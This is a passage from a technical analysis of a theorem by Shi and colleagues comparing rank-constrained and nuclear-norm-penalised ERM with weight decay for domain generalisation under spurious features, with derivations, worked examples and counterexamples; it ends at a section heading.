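The spurious weight approaches zero as $c$ grows. Zheng and Teng found that ERM came closer to the invariant solution with thirty domains ($c$ from 1 to 30) than with three ($c$ = 1, 2 and 3), with $b = 1$ in both cases. They credit the larger shift between domains. But the average of $c$ also rose from 2 to 15.5, which by itself cuts the spurious weight from 0.33 to 0.06, so thirty identical domains with $c = 15.5$ would have worked equally well.

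Their experiment on Colored MNIST has the same ambiguity. The colour disagreed with the label in 10% of one training domain, in either 20% or 50% of the other, and in 90% of the test domain. Changing the second domain's rate from 20% to 50% raised ERM's test accuracy from 28.3% to 49.5%, compared with 64.5% for a model trained on greyscale digits. It also reduced the drop in accuracy from swapping the colours in the 10% domain, from 54.7 points to 32.7.

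The wider gap also changed which feature was the better predictor. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time at best. Across the two training domains combined, colour predicts it 85% of the time with the narrow gap and 70% with the wide one. When the two features conflict, the most accurate rule on the training data therefore follows colour with the narrow gap and shape with the wide one. A model that could read both features perfectly but use only one would make the same switch.

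## A theorem in which a rank constraint beats weight decay

Shi and colleagues prove their theorem in a setting where, as they hypothesise, every invariant feature predicts the label better than any single spurious feature. An earlier workshop version, *Domain Generalization with Nuclear Norm Regularization*, gives the intuition that weight decay keeps every feature that correlates with the label, even weakly, while a rank limit keeps only those that correlate strongly.

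### The data

The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each input has $d$ features $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_d$ with values between −1 and 1. It is easier to work with $z_j = y\,\tilde z_j$, which is positive when the feature points to the correct label and negative when it points to the wrong one.

There are $r$ invariant features. For each of them, $z_j$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ in both training and test, so it always has the right sign, and any one invariant feature is enough to classify every example correctly. The other $d-r$ features are spurious. In training, $z_j$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$ and uniform on $[-1,0]$ with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$, which gives a mean of

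$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\gamma\right) - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\gamma\right) = \gamma.$$

At test time the two probabilities swap and the mean becomes $-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, a spurious feature points to the correct label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. Both types of feature have magnitudes uniform on $[0,1]$, so they differ only in how often the sign is right. All the features are independent given the label.

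Shi and colleagues require $3/\sqrt r < \gamma < \tfrac12$. The upper limit makes spurious features weaker than invariant ones, and the lower limit separates them from noise. Both limits can hold only if $r$, the number of invariant features, is greater than 36. With 37 invariant features, each spurious feature must agree with the label in more than 99.3% of training examples. The threshold falls to 80% with 100 invariant features and 53% with 10,000.

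### The model

The model has one trainable weight per feature. Its internal representation is $\Phi(x)_j = w_j\,\tilde z_j(x)$, and the final layer adds these numbers up with every coefficient fixed at one:

$$f_w(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\tilde z_j(x).$$

The prediction is correct when the *margin*, $M = y f_w(x) = \sum_j w_j z_j$, is positive.

In this model, the rank of the feature matrix is the number of nonzero weights. For a batch of more than $d$ examples, let $\tilde Z$ be the matrix of unscaled features, so that the feature matrix is $\tilde Z\,\mathrm{diag}(w)$. The columns of $\tilde Z$ are linearly independent with probability 1, so setting a nonzero weight to zero removes one column and lowers the rank by one.

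Shi and colleagues compare two objectives, both using the logistic loss $\ell(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$. The first is ERM with weight decay, and the second is rank-constrained ERM with a bound $B$:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb E\big[\ell(M)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w\; \mathbb E\big[\ell(M)\big] \;\text{ with at most } B \text{ nonzero weights.}$$

The expectations are over the whole training distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data, so memorisation and small-sample effects do not affect the result.

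### Weight decay keeps every feature

The first lemma describes the solution under weight decay. All invariant features get the same weight $\alpha$, all spurious features get the same weight $\beta$, and

$$0 < \beta < \alpha < \frac{1}{\sqrt r}, \qquad \frac{\alpha}{\beta} < \frac{3}{4\gamma}.$$

The equal weights follow from symmetry. Any two invariant features have the same distribution, so swapping their weights leaves the objective unchanged. The objective is also strictly convex, so if the weights differed, replacing both with their average would lower it. The same argument applies to any two spurious features. Shi and colleagues took this idea from a lemma in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023).

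For the rest, let $s(m) = 1/(1+e^m)$, which is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows. At the optimum, the benefit of increasing a weight slightly equals the cost, so for every feature

$$\lambda w_j = \mathbb E\big[s(M)\,z_j\big].$$

If the spurious weights were zero, the margin would be independent of the spurious features. The right side would then equal $\gamma\,\mathbb E[s(M)]$, which is positive, while the left side would be zero, so $\beta$ must be positive. A squared penalty is almost zero for a very small weight, so any feature with a positive relation to the label gets some weight, even if the relation is weak. But $\beta$ must be smaller than $\alpha$, because otherwise exchanging the weights of an invariant and a spurious feature would lower the loss.

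The bound $\alpha < 1/\sqrt r$ depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$. If $\alpha$ were at least $1/\sqrt r$, the invariant features alone would contribute at least $\sqrt r/2$ to the average margin. Then $s(M)$ would be exponentially small in $\sqrt r$ for almost all examples, while $\lambda\alpha$ would be at least $\lambda/\sqrt r$. The two quantities can't be equal unless $\lambda$ is tiny. The proof of the lemma uses a condition on $\lambda$ that the printed statement omits.

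For the ratio, take one invariant feature $z_k$ and one spurious feature $z_l$ and divide their two conditions:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \frac{\mathbb E[s(M)\,z_k]}{\mathbb E[s(M)\,z_l]}.$$

When all the weights are very small, $s(M)$ is nearly constant and the ratio is just the ratio of the means, $1/(2\gamma)$. In general, $s(M)$ is smaller when $z_k$ is larger, so the numerator is at most $\tfrac12\mathbb E[s(M)]$. The same effect reduces the denominator, but only slightly. Raising $z_l$ by $t$ shrinks $s(M)$ by a factor of at most $e^{\beta t}$, and this lowers the weighted average of $z_l$ from $\gamma$ to no less than $\gamma-\beta$. Since $\beta < 1/\sqrt r < \gamma/3$,

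$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \le \frac{1/2}{\gamma-\beta} < \frac{3}{4\gamma}.$$

This argument is a little shorter than the printed one and gives the same constant. It also shows why the theorem requires $\gamma > 3/\sqrt r$, since otherwise $\beta$ might not be small compared with $\gamma$.

### A rank limit keeps only invariant features

The second lemma covers rank-constrained ERM with a bound $B$ between 1 and $r$. The optimal solution uses exactly $B$ features, and all of them are invariant.

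To see why, suppose a spurious feature had a nonzero weight $\theta$. At most $B-1$ invariant features could then have nonzero weights, so at least one would be unused. Setting the spurious weight to zero and giving the unused invariant feature the weight $|\theta|$ does not increase the number of nonzero weights. The spurious feature added $|\theta|u$ to the margin on some examples and subtracted it on others, with $u$ uniform on $[0,1]$. The invariant feature has the same distribution of magnitudes but always adds to the margin. The swap therefore lowers the loss, so the original solution was not optimal.

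Similar steps complete the proof. If the model used fewer than $B$ features, giving a small positive weight to an unused invariant feature would raise every margin. If an invariant feature had a negative weight, reversing that weight's sign would do the same. The solution is therefore a sum of invariant features with positive weights, and it classifies every test example correctly.

This lemma has a small gap, because the rank-constrained objective has no minimum. When a linear rule separates the two classes, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the logistic loss toward zero without reaching it, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Here one invariant feature already separates them. Adding a little weight decay gives the objective a minimum, and the swap still works because it doesn't change the sum of squared weights.

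### The proposition

Shi and colleagues, who published the paper at the 2024 Conference on Parsimony and Learning, combine the two lemmas in a proposition. Its conditions, including the one on $\gamma$ from the data model, are:

- $3/\sqrt r < \gamma < \tfrac12$;
- $1 \le B \le r$, so the rank bound is no larger than the number of invariant features;
- $d > r/\gamma^2 + r$, so there are more than $r/\gamma^2$ spurious features;
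- $\lambda$ is larger than some constant times $\sqrt r\,/\exp(\sqrt r/5)$;
- $r > C$ for some constant $C$ below 20.

Rank-constrained ERM then has an out-of-distribution accuracy of 100%, and ERM with weight decay has an accuracy of at most $\exp(-r/10)$.

The last condition is redundant, because the first already implies $r > 36$. Since $\gamma$ is below ½, the third condition requires more than four times as many spurious features as invariant ones. The smallest problem the proposition covers has 37 invariant and 149 spurious features. The proposition needs the condition on $\lambda$ because ERM with a vanishing penalty and unlimited data would itself approach the invariant solution.

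The 100% follows directly from the second lemma. For weight decay, the average margin at test time is

$$\frac{\alpha r}{2} - \beta\gamma(d-r) \;<\; \beta\left(\frac{3r}{8\gamma} - \gamma(d-r)\right) \;<\; -\frac{5\beta r}{8\gamma}.$$

The first inequality uses the bound on $\alpha/\beta$, and the second uses the number of spurious features. A negative average doesn't yet mean that nearly every example is wrong, so the proof also has to control the spread. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded variables lands far from its mean. Here it shows that the margin is nonnegative with probability at most

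$$\exp\left(-\frac{4(d-r)\gamma^2 - 3r}{10}\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{r}{10}\right).$$

### An example with 100 invariant features

Let $r = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, which satisfies the first condition because $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$. The proposition then requires more than $100/0.16 = 625$ spurious features, so we use 626.

The first lemma gives $\alpha/\beta < 1.875$. At test time the invariant features contribute $50\alpha < 93.75\beta$ to the average margin, and the spurious features contribute $-0.4 \times 626\,\beta = -250.4\beta$. The average margin is therefore below $-156\beta$, whatever the exact weights are.

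For $\lambda = 1$, solving the two optimality conditions gives approximately $\alpha = 0.0142$ and $\beta = 0.0113$, a ratio of 1.25.

| Contribution to the average margin | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invariant features | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 626 spurious features | +2.83 | −2.83 |
| Total | +3.54 | −2.12 |

Each spurious feature is a weaker predictor than each invariant one, but the spurious features together supply 80% of the training margin. The standard deviation of the margin is about 0.12, so the test average is about 17 standard deviations below zero and the model gets essentially everything wrong. The proposition's bound, $e^{-10}$ or about 0.005%, is loose by comparison. Such extreme failure depends on the spurious correlations reversing. If the spurious features merely stopped being informative, the average margin would be +0.71 and nearly all predictions would be correct.

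Any rank bound from 1 to 100 gives 100% accuracy on the same data. With a bound of 1, the model uses a single invariant feature and ignores the other 725.

### From the rank bound to ERM-NU

The rank-constrained problem is hard to optimise directly, so Shi and colleagues first replace the bound with a penalty, $\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}\,\Phi(X)$, and then replace the rank with the nuclear norm to get ERM-NU. They prove the proposition only for the rank bound, so its relevance to ERM-NU depends on how much these replacements change the problem.

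Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, note that the nuclear norm of a diagonal matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the model with one weight per feature, the nuclear norm is proportional to $\sum_j |w_j|$ if the columns of $\tilde Z$ are perpendicular and have equal length.

The columns in the theorem have equal length on average, but they are not perpendicular, because features that predict the same label overlap. For two features with weight 1, perpendicular columns would give a nuclear norm of 1.15 after dividing by the square root of the batch size. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and a large batch, the value is about 1.10 for one invariant and one spurious feature, and about 1.05 for two invariant features. The sum of absolute weights is therefore an approximation, and the exact penalty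 is slightly smaller for two invariant features than for a mixed pair.

The theorem's conclusion still holds under the approximation, which replaces weight decay with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$. Unlike a squared penalty, this one grows at the full rate $\lambda$ as soon as a weight leaves zero. A feature's weight therefore stays at zero unless its benefit, the rate at which increasing the weight would reduce the loss, exceeds $\lambda$. In the best solution that uses only invariant features, each of those features satisfies $\mathbb E[s(M)z_k] = \lambda$. A spurious feature is independent of that solution's margin $M$, so its benefit would be $\gamma\,\mathbb E[s(M)]$. This is below $\lambda$ as long as the average of $z_k$, weighted by $s(M)$, is greater than $\gamma$. Since the problem is convex, no solution that uses spurious features can then do better.

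For $r = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the condition holds while $\alpha$ is below about 1.2, which covers every $\lambda$ from just under 0.25 down to less than $10^{-22}$. Within that range, the penalised model keeps all 100 invariant features and none of the spurious ones, and nobody has to know $r$ in advance. When $\lambda$ is 0.25 or above, all the weights are zero. The argument relies on unlimited data, independent features and a final layer that cannot rescale them.

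Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, ran a finite-sample regression experiment with a model that again had one weight per feature and a final layer of ones. They generated invariant features, spurious features and "nuanced" features, which are weakly related to the label. They trained the model on three domains and tested it on a fourth. They treat the nuclear norm in this model as the sum of the absolute weights.

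| Penalty | Error on new data from the training domains | Error on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 63.9 |
| Squared weights | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| Absolute weights | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| Both | 3.2 | 11.8 |

The standard errors in the last column are around 4 for the three penalised models, so the experiment doesn't show that penalising absolute weights beats weight decay. Without a penalty, the training error was below 0.001, which suggests that much of the benefit of any penalty came from reducing overfitting. The absolute penalty set 68% of the spurious weights to zero, but also 49% of the invariant ones. Adding the squared penalty lowered these shares to 56% and 35%.

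Recht and colleagues prove that minimising the nuclear norm can exactly find the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations. Their result requires the equations to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Training a network is not a problem of this kind, so their guarantee does not extend to ERM-NU.

Adding the nuclear norm to the loss takes two extra lines of code. Shi and colleagues apply the penalty to each training batch while fine-tuning a pretrained network, with defaults of 0.01 for $\lambda$ and 32 for the batch size. Their ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the matrix for a batch of 32 has rank at most 32 even without the penalty. The theorem equates rank with the number of features in use, which requires batches with more examples than features.

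### A simulation with two features

Shi and colleagues also illustrated ERM-NU on synthetic data with one invariant feature $x_1$ and one spurious feature $x_2$. The distributions are those of the theorem with $\gamma = 0.2$, so the spurious feature points to the correct label in 70% of training examples and 30% of test examples. They trained a linear feature extractor $\Phi(x) = Ax$, with a 2 × 2 matrix $A$, by gradient descent. Plain ERM scored 0.76 out of distribution and ERM-NU scored 0.94.

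These accuracies show roughly how much each model used the spurious feature. Suppose a linear classifier gives $x_2$ a weight $\rho$ times that of $x_1$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. It makes a mistake only when $x_2$ points the wrong way and outweighs $x_1$, which happens with probability $0.7 \times \rho/2$ at test time. An accuracy of 0.76 then corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.69$, 0.94 to $\rho \approx 0.17$, and 1.00 to a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone. ERM-NU therefore greatly reduced the reliance on the spurious feature but didn't remove it.

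Shi and colleagues describe in-distribution accuracy as nearly perfect for both models. This can't hold for ERM on new data from the stated distribution. The test distribution differs from the training distribution only in its ratio of matching to conflicting cases, which is 30 to 70 instead of 70 to 30, so no classifier's error rate can grow by a factor of more than 7/3. ERM's test error of 24% therefore implies an in-distribution error of at least 10%. A small training sample that the model fitted almost perfectly would explain the discrepancy.

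ERM's score can also depend on when training stops, because gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction very slowly, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017).

This simulation is far outside the proposition's conditions, which require at least 37 invariant features, and it compares ERM-NU with plain ERM instead of weight decay. The feature extractor can also mix $x_1$ and $x_2$, so even a rank-one $A$ can represent any linear classifier, and something other than the rank must explain the improvement.

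One candidate is the size of the scores. For a final layer of fixed length, the smallest nuclear norm that produces a given set of scores $f(x_i)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i f(x_i)^2}$, whichever features those scores use. With weights $a$ on $x_1$ and $b$ on $x_2$, the average squared score in training is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{3} + 0.2\,ab.$$

The last term increases the penalty for using both features with the same sign, because the features usually agree and so produce large scores. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the scores small, the best ratio $b/a$ is about 0.11, compared with 0.4 under strong weight decay. These ratios give test accuracies of 0.96 and 0.86, respectively. The first is close to the 0.94 that Shi and colleagues measured for ERM-NU.

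## Which assumptions the theorem needs

Shi and colleagues prove that rank-constrained ERM classifies every test example correctly on data where weight decay misclassifies almost all of them. They don't vary their assumptions one at a time, so this section does so with counterexamples and calculations, which are original unless attributed to a source. Several reuse the earlier example with 100 invariant features, 626 spurious features and $\gamma = 0.4$, where each spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples.

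### Invariant features are the better predictors

In Colored MNIST, which Zheng and Teng also used, the spurious feature, colour, predicts the label better in training than the digit's shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset by labelling the handwritten digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, flipping a quarter of the labels at random, and then colouring most digits to match the resulting label. In their version, colour predicts the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test, while shape predicts it 75% of the time in both.

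| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, so the network must have memorised some examples as well as using colour. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, searches for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. It can exclude colour because colour disagrees with the label in 20% of one training environment and 10% of the other. A rank limit on the pooled data does not use that difference.

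If a model can use only one feature, and that feature is right with probability $p$, its lowest possible logistic loss is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is 0.42 for colour and 0.56 for shape, so a model limited to one feature uses colour and gets 10% test accuracy. Without the limit, the best weights are 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape. The model still predicts the label that colour indicates whenever the two disagree, so its test accuracy is also 10%. However, its average test loss is 1.38, compared with 1.72 for the one-feature model, and a retrained last layer can still use shape. The poster for the workshop version of the paper by Shi and colleagues lists Colored MNIST among its datasets, but the published paper reports results only on five others.

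The same reversal occurs in the theorem's own data model if each invariant feature is right with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ instead of always, and everything else is unchanged. If $\delta > \gamma$, replacing a spurious feature with an unused invariant one still lowers the loss, so the invariant features don't have to be perfect. If $\delta < \gamma$, the opposite replacement lowers the loss, and a rank-constrained model uses only spurious features as long as the rank bound is no larger than the number of spurious features.

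Suppose 400 invariant features are right 75% of the time, and 100 spurious features are right 85% of the time in training and 15% at test. With a rank limit of 100, the model uses exactly the spurious features. Its average test margin is 7.6 standard deviations below zero, so it gets nearly every test example wrong. Heavy weight decay instead makes each weight proportional to the feature's average, which is 0.25 for an invariant feature and 0.35 for a spurious one. The resulting model has an average test margin 4.2 standard deviations above zero and gets nearly every test example right.

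Low-capacity solutions may not use even a perfect invariant signal if it is spread over many coordinates. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a regression problem with $n$ examples and $2n$ inputs. The first $n$ inputs cause the outcome, but predicting from them takes very large weights. The other $n$ are effects of the outcome whose strength depends on the environment, and tiny weights are enough to predict from them. They conclude that low-capacity solutions will use the effects. The same holds if capacity is measured by rank, because all $n$ effects are multiples of the outcome and vary along a single direction, while the causes can vary along $n$. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every invariant feature has a single coordinate that is sufficient by itself.

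### Each feature has its own coordinate

As noted earlier, a linear two-class model can store its score, $f(x) = v^\top x$ for some vector $v$, as its only feature. For any final layer $a$, the extractor

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{v^\top x}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

produces this score, since $a^\top\Phi(x) = v^\top x$. Every feature vector is a multiple of $a$, so the feature matrix has rank one. With the theorem's final layer of ones, each of the $d$ coordinates simply contains $v^\top x/d$. If the extractor can be any linear map, rank-constrained ERM therefore has the same solutions as plain ERM.

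Weight decay already leads to such an extractor. Among matrices $A$ with $A^\top a = v$, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is $a v^\top/\|a\|^2$, which has rank one. In the example with 626 spurious features, a linear extractor trained with strong weight decay would satisfy the tightest possible rank bound and still fail on nearly every test example.

The same reasoning extends to more classes. With $m$ classes, only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so any linear classifier on a given set of features needs at most $m-1$ directions. VLCS, one of the five benchmarks, has five classes and so needs at most four. Shi and colleagues measured a stable rank of about 50 for its features without the nuclear norm penalty. In principle, a network could discard most of those directions without changing any predictions.

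Arjovsky and colleagues characterise invariance for linear models without referring to rank. A predictor $v$ has an invariant representation exactly when $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ for every environment $e$, where $R^e$ is the average loss in that environment. Their guarantee for unseen environments requires fewer training environments when the representation has higher rank. With $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $k$, it requires roughly $d-k+d/k$ sufficiently varied training environments, which for ten inputs is 19 at rank 1 but only 7 at rank 5. They call this encouraging because higher-rank representations destroy less information.

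When the extractor can mix features, a nuclear norm penalty still limits the size of the scores, as in the simulation with two features. To see why, let $f$ be the vector of scores for a batch. Since $f = \Phi(X)a$,

$$\|f\| \le \sigma_1\|a\| \le \|\Phi(X)\|_*\,\|a\|,$$

and the rank-one extractor above turns both inequalities into equalities. The smallest nuclear norm that can produce these scores is thus $\|f\|/\|a\|$, so with a fixed final layer ERM-NU amounts to a penalty on the size of the outputs.

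*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes almost the same penalty under the name *spectral decoupling*. Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the outputs, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2$.

A strong penalty on the outputs favours a steady margin, because of all margins with the same average, a constant one has the smallest mean square. If the features are independent given the label, each weight is proportional to

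$$\frac{\text{mean of } z_j}{\text{variance of } z_j}.$$

In the theorem's data, this is 6 for an invariant feature and about 2.3 for a spurious feature with $\gamma = 0.4$. Weight decay gives a less favourable ratio of 0.5 to 0.4.

A steady spurious feature can benefit from the same preference. Suppose the bird's clarity varies uniformly between 0 and 1, as for the theorem's invariant features, and the background always has strength 1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The formula gives 6 for the bird and 0.9/0.19 = 4.7 for the background. The model then misclassifies 79% of birds on the wrong background, namely those with a clarity below 0.79. With separate coordinates, a model limited to one feature would have selected the bird, which always matches the label.

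### The bound is no larger than the number of invariant features

The proposition requires the rank bound $B$ to be at most $r$, the number of invariant features, but nobody knows $r$ for a real dataset. In the theorem this requirement is easy to satisfy, since even $B = 1$ gives perfect accuracy. It becomes restrictive when a single invariant feature is not enough.

Consider 25 invariant features that each match the label 75% of the time, and 100 spurious features that each match it 70% of the time in training and 30% at test. Every feature is either 1 or −1, and the features are independent given the label.

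| Rank bound | Features used | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 invariant | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 5 invariant | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 25 | 25 invariant | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 25 invariant, 25 spurious | over 99.9% | about 80% |
| 125 | all | over 99.9% | about 1% |

The best bound is 25, but in-distribution accuracy keeps rising beyond it. Someone choosing the bound on ordinary validation data would therefore pick a larger one, and nothing in the training distribution shows where the invariant features end.

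Replacing the bound with a penalty doesn't remove this problem. A penalty on absolute weights gives the right answer over a very wide range of strengths $\lambda$ if the invariant features are perfect, as the theorem assumes. But the features here are imperfect, so as $\lambda$ falls to zero the solution approaches the unpenalised weights, which use every spurious feature.

In their benchmark experiments, Shi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training data. They found that out-of-distribution accuracy rises and then falls as $\lambda$ increases. They suggest that a moderate penalty removes spurious features and a strong one starts to remove invariant features too. This explanation fits the table, though their measurements of stable rank don't show which features the penalty removed.

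### Weight decay is not too weak

The proposition covers ERM with weight decay only if the penalty strength $\lambda$ is larger than a constant times $\sqrt r/\exp(\sqrt r/5)$, where $r$ is the number of invariant features. The paper doesn't give the constant. If it were 1, the threshold would be 1.35 for 100 invariant features, 0.057 for 1,000 and 0.0000002 for 10,000. Sagawa and colleagues used 0.0001 as their weaker setting on Waterbirds, which would then satisfy the condition only with about 4,500 or more invariant features.

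Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because every combination of feature values that occurs at test can also occur in training. For a single spurious feature, any given value is at most $(\tfrac12+\gamma)/(\tfrac12-\gamma)$ times as likely at test as in training. The features are independent given the label, so these ratios multiply. For any classifier,

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\tfrac12+\gamma}{\tfrac12-\gamma}\right)^{d-r} \times\; \text{training error},$$

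where training error means the error on the whole training distribution, not just on a sample. ERM with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty drives the training error to zero, and this forces the test error to zero as well.

This argument is of no practical use in the theorem's setting. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and 626 spurious features, the factor is $9^{626}$, or about $10^{597}$. A model that weights the spurious features equally and ignores the invariant ones has a training error below $10^{-98}$, but it gets essentially every test example wrong. No training set anyone could collect would contain an example that this model gets wrong, so a low error on a finite training sample gives no information about the test error.

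The required penalty is just as extreme. With unlimited data, the optimality conditions for this example imply that weight decay gives a positive average test margin only when $\lambda$ falls to about $10^{-190}$. The proposition's condition on $\lambda$ is therefore much stricter than necessary, and weight decay fails far outside the range of $\lambda$ that the proof covers.

The same bound is useful when only the group proportions change between training and test. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water make up 3.8% of the training images and 38.9% of the test images, the largest increase of any group. If each group's images have the same distribution in both sets, a classifier's test error is at most about ten times its error on new images in the training proportions. Classifying by background alone comes close to this limit, with an error of 5% in the training proportions and 50% in the test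 proportions.

On their workshop poster, Shi and colleagues conclude that nuclear norm regularisation "works better than ERM or ERM-weight-decay". The proposition only compares a rank bound with sufficiently strong weight decay, so the comparison with plain ERM depends on their experiments.

### Spurious features are numerous

Since heavy weight decay makes each weight proportional to its feature's average, the average test margin is proportional to

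$$\frac r4 - (d-r)\gamma^2,$$

which is negative only if there are more than $r/(4\gamma^2)$ spurious features. The proposition asks for four times as many. Part of the gap arises because the proposition covers a range of penalty strengths. Its bound on the ratio of the weights guarantees a negative average once there are $3r/(8\gamma^2)$ spurious features. The rest makes the average negative enough to ensure that almost every individual example is wrong.

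With 100 invariant features and $\gamma = 0.4$, the three thresholds are 156, 234 and 625. The table below gives test accuracy for different numbers of spurious features, using a normal approximation for the two penalties. ERM-NU reduces to the penalty on the outputs when the extractor can mix features. Both penalties are strong enough to keep the scores small. The rank bound applies to features on separate coordinates.

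| Spurious features | Weight decay | Penalty on outputs | Rank bound of 100 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 150 | 66% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 83% | 100% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 626 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100% |

Weight decay is harmless when there are no more spurious features than invariant ones. The output penalty works with about twice as many spurious features as weight decay does, and its average test margin turns negative at 325 of them. But it fails as completely as weight decay on the 626 features for which the proposition guarantees 100%. The guarantee for the rank bound therefore does not extend to ERM-NU once the extractor can mix features.

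Weaker spurious features do the same damage only if there are far more of them. With 1,000 invariant features and $\gamma = 0.1$, meaning each spurious feature predicts the label correctly 60% of the time in training, the threshold under heavy weight decay is 25,000 spurious features.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the opposite assumptions about associations that the selection of fine-tuning data introduces by accident. It assumes that the spurious part occupies a few strong directions, while the task signal is spread over many directions of roughly equal strength, each weaker than even the weakest spurious direction. These assumptions concern matrices with the dimensions of a layer's weights, not a feature matrix, so they don't directly contradict the theorem. But reducing such a matrix to its leading directions would tend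 to keep the spurious part and discard much of the task signal. Experiments in which rank penalties increase bias suggest the same risk.

### The nuclear norm can replace the rank

The proposition limits the number of features in use, whereas ERM-NU penalises the nuclear norm. With two features, the difference can be worked out exactly. Let $F$ be the matrix whose two columns are the weighted features, and let $G = F^\top F$ be its *Gram matrix*, which contains the inner products of the columns. The trace of $G$ is $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ and its determinant is $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$, so

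$$\|F\|_* = \sigma_1+\sigma_2 = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr} G + 2\sqrt{\det G}}.$$

If the unweighted columns have length 1 and inner product $c$, and the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, this becomes

$$\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2|w_1 w_2|\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

For perpendicular features ($c = 0$), the result is $|w_1|+|w_2|$, the L1 penalty, which can set weights to zero. For identical features ($c = 1$), it is $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, the L2 norm, whose square is the weight decay penalty. All other cases lie in between:

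| Inner product $c$ | Nuclear norm for weights (1, 1) | Nuclear norm for weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.51 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The more two features overlap, the more the nuclear norm favours using both. Weight decay has this property, and the theorem's argument against weight decay depends on it.

Grave, Obozinski and Bach (2011) proved the general version in *Trace Lasso*, which studies the penalty $\|X\,\mathrm{Diag}(w)\|_*$ for linear models. This penalty is the nuclear norm of the theorem's feature matrix. For any number of features of length 1, it lies between the L2 and L1 norms of the weights and depends on the data only through the inner products of the features. An L1 penalty tends to select one of two highly correlated features almost at random, so Grave and colleagues designed theirs to keep both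 and give a more stable answer. Keeping both is useful when the two features are equally trustworthy but harmful when one is spurious.

In the four-point version of Waterbirds, the two features have $c = 0.9$ if the background matches the label 95% of the time. Adding a small weight $b$ on the background to a model that uses only the bird lowers the loss 0.9 times as fast as increasing the bird's weight. An L1 penalty grows equally fast with either weight, so the background's weight stays at zero. The nuclear norm grows only $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.44$ times as fast with the background's weight as with the bird's, so the background gets a positive weight at every penalty strength that leaves the model with any nonzero weights. The nuclear norm has this effect whenever the background matches the label more than 85.4% of the time, which is when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-c^2}$.

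With the nuclear norm divided by the square root of the batch size, the background's weight relative to the bird's is 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.41 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and it approaches 0.76 for the strongest penalties. The classifier still follows the bird whenever the two conflict, because both features have the same strength in this example. But at a ratio of 0.76, it would misclassify a bird with half the usual strength on the wrong background.

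An extractor that can mix features avoids this particular error. The penalty then applies to the size of the outputs, and the bird alone gives a constant margin, so the background gets no weight. The rank bound requires separate coordinates, but they don't always help ERM-NU.

In the theorem's setting, replacing the rank with the nuclear norm matters less. With one invariant and one spurious feature drawn from the theorem's distributions, the nuclear norm can exclude the spurious feature only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.4, while a rank bound of one excludes it for every $\gamma$ below 0.5. With 100 invariant features, the limit for the nuclear norm rises to about 0.48 because invariant features overlap more. At $\gamma = 0.4$, each of them adds 0.34 to the norm per unit of weight, while a new spurious feature adds 0.42. Using the nuclear norm is therefore safest when there are many invariant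 features, and riskiest when there is only one and a spurious feature is almost as accurate.

### Features are independent and uniform

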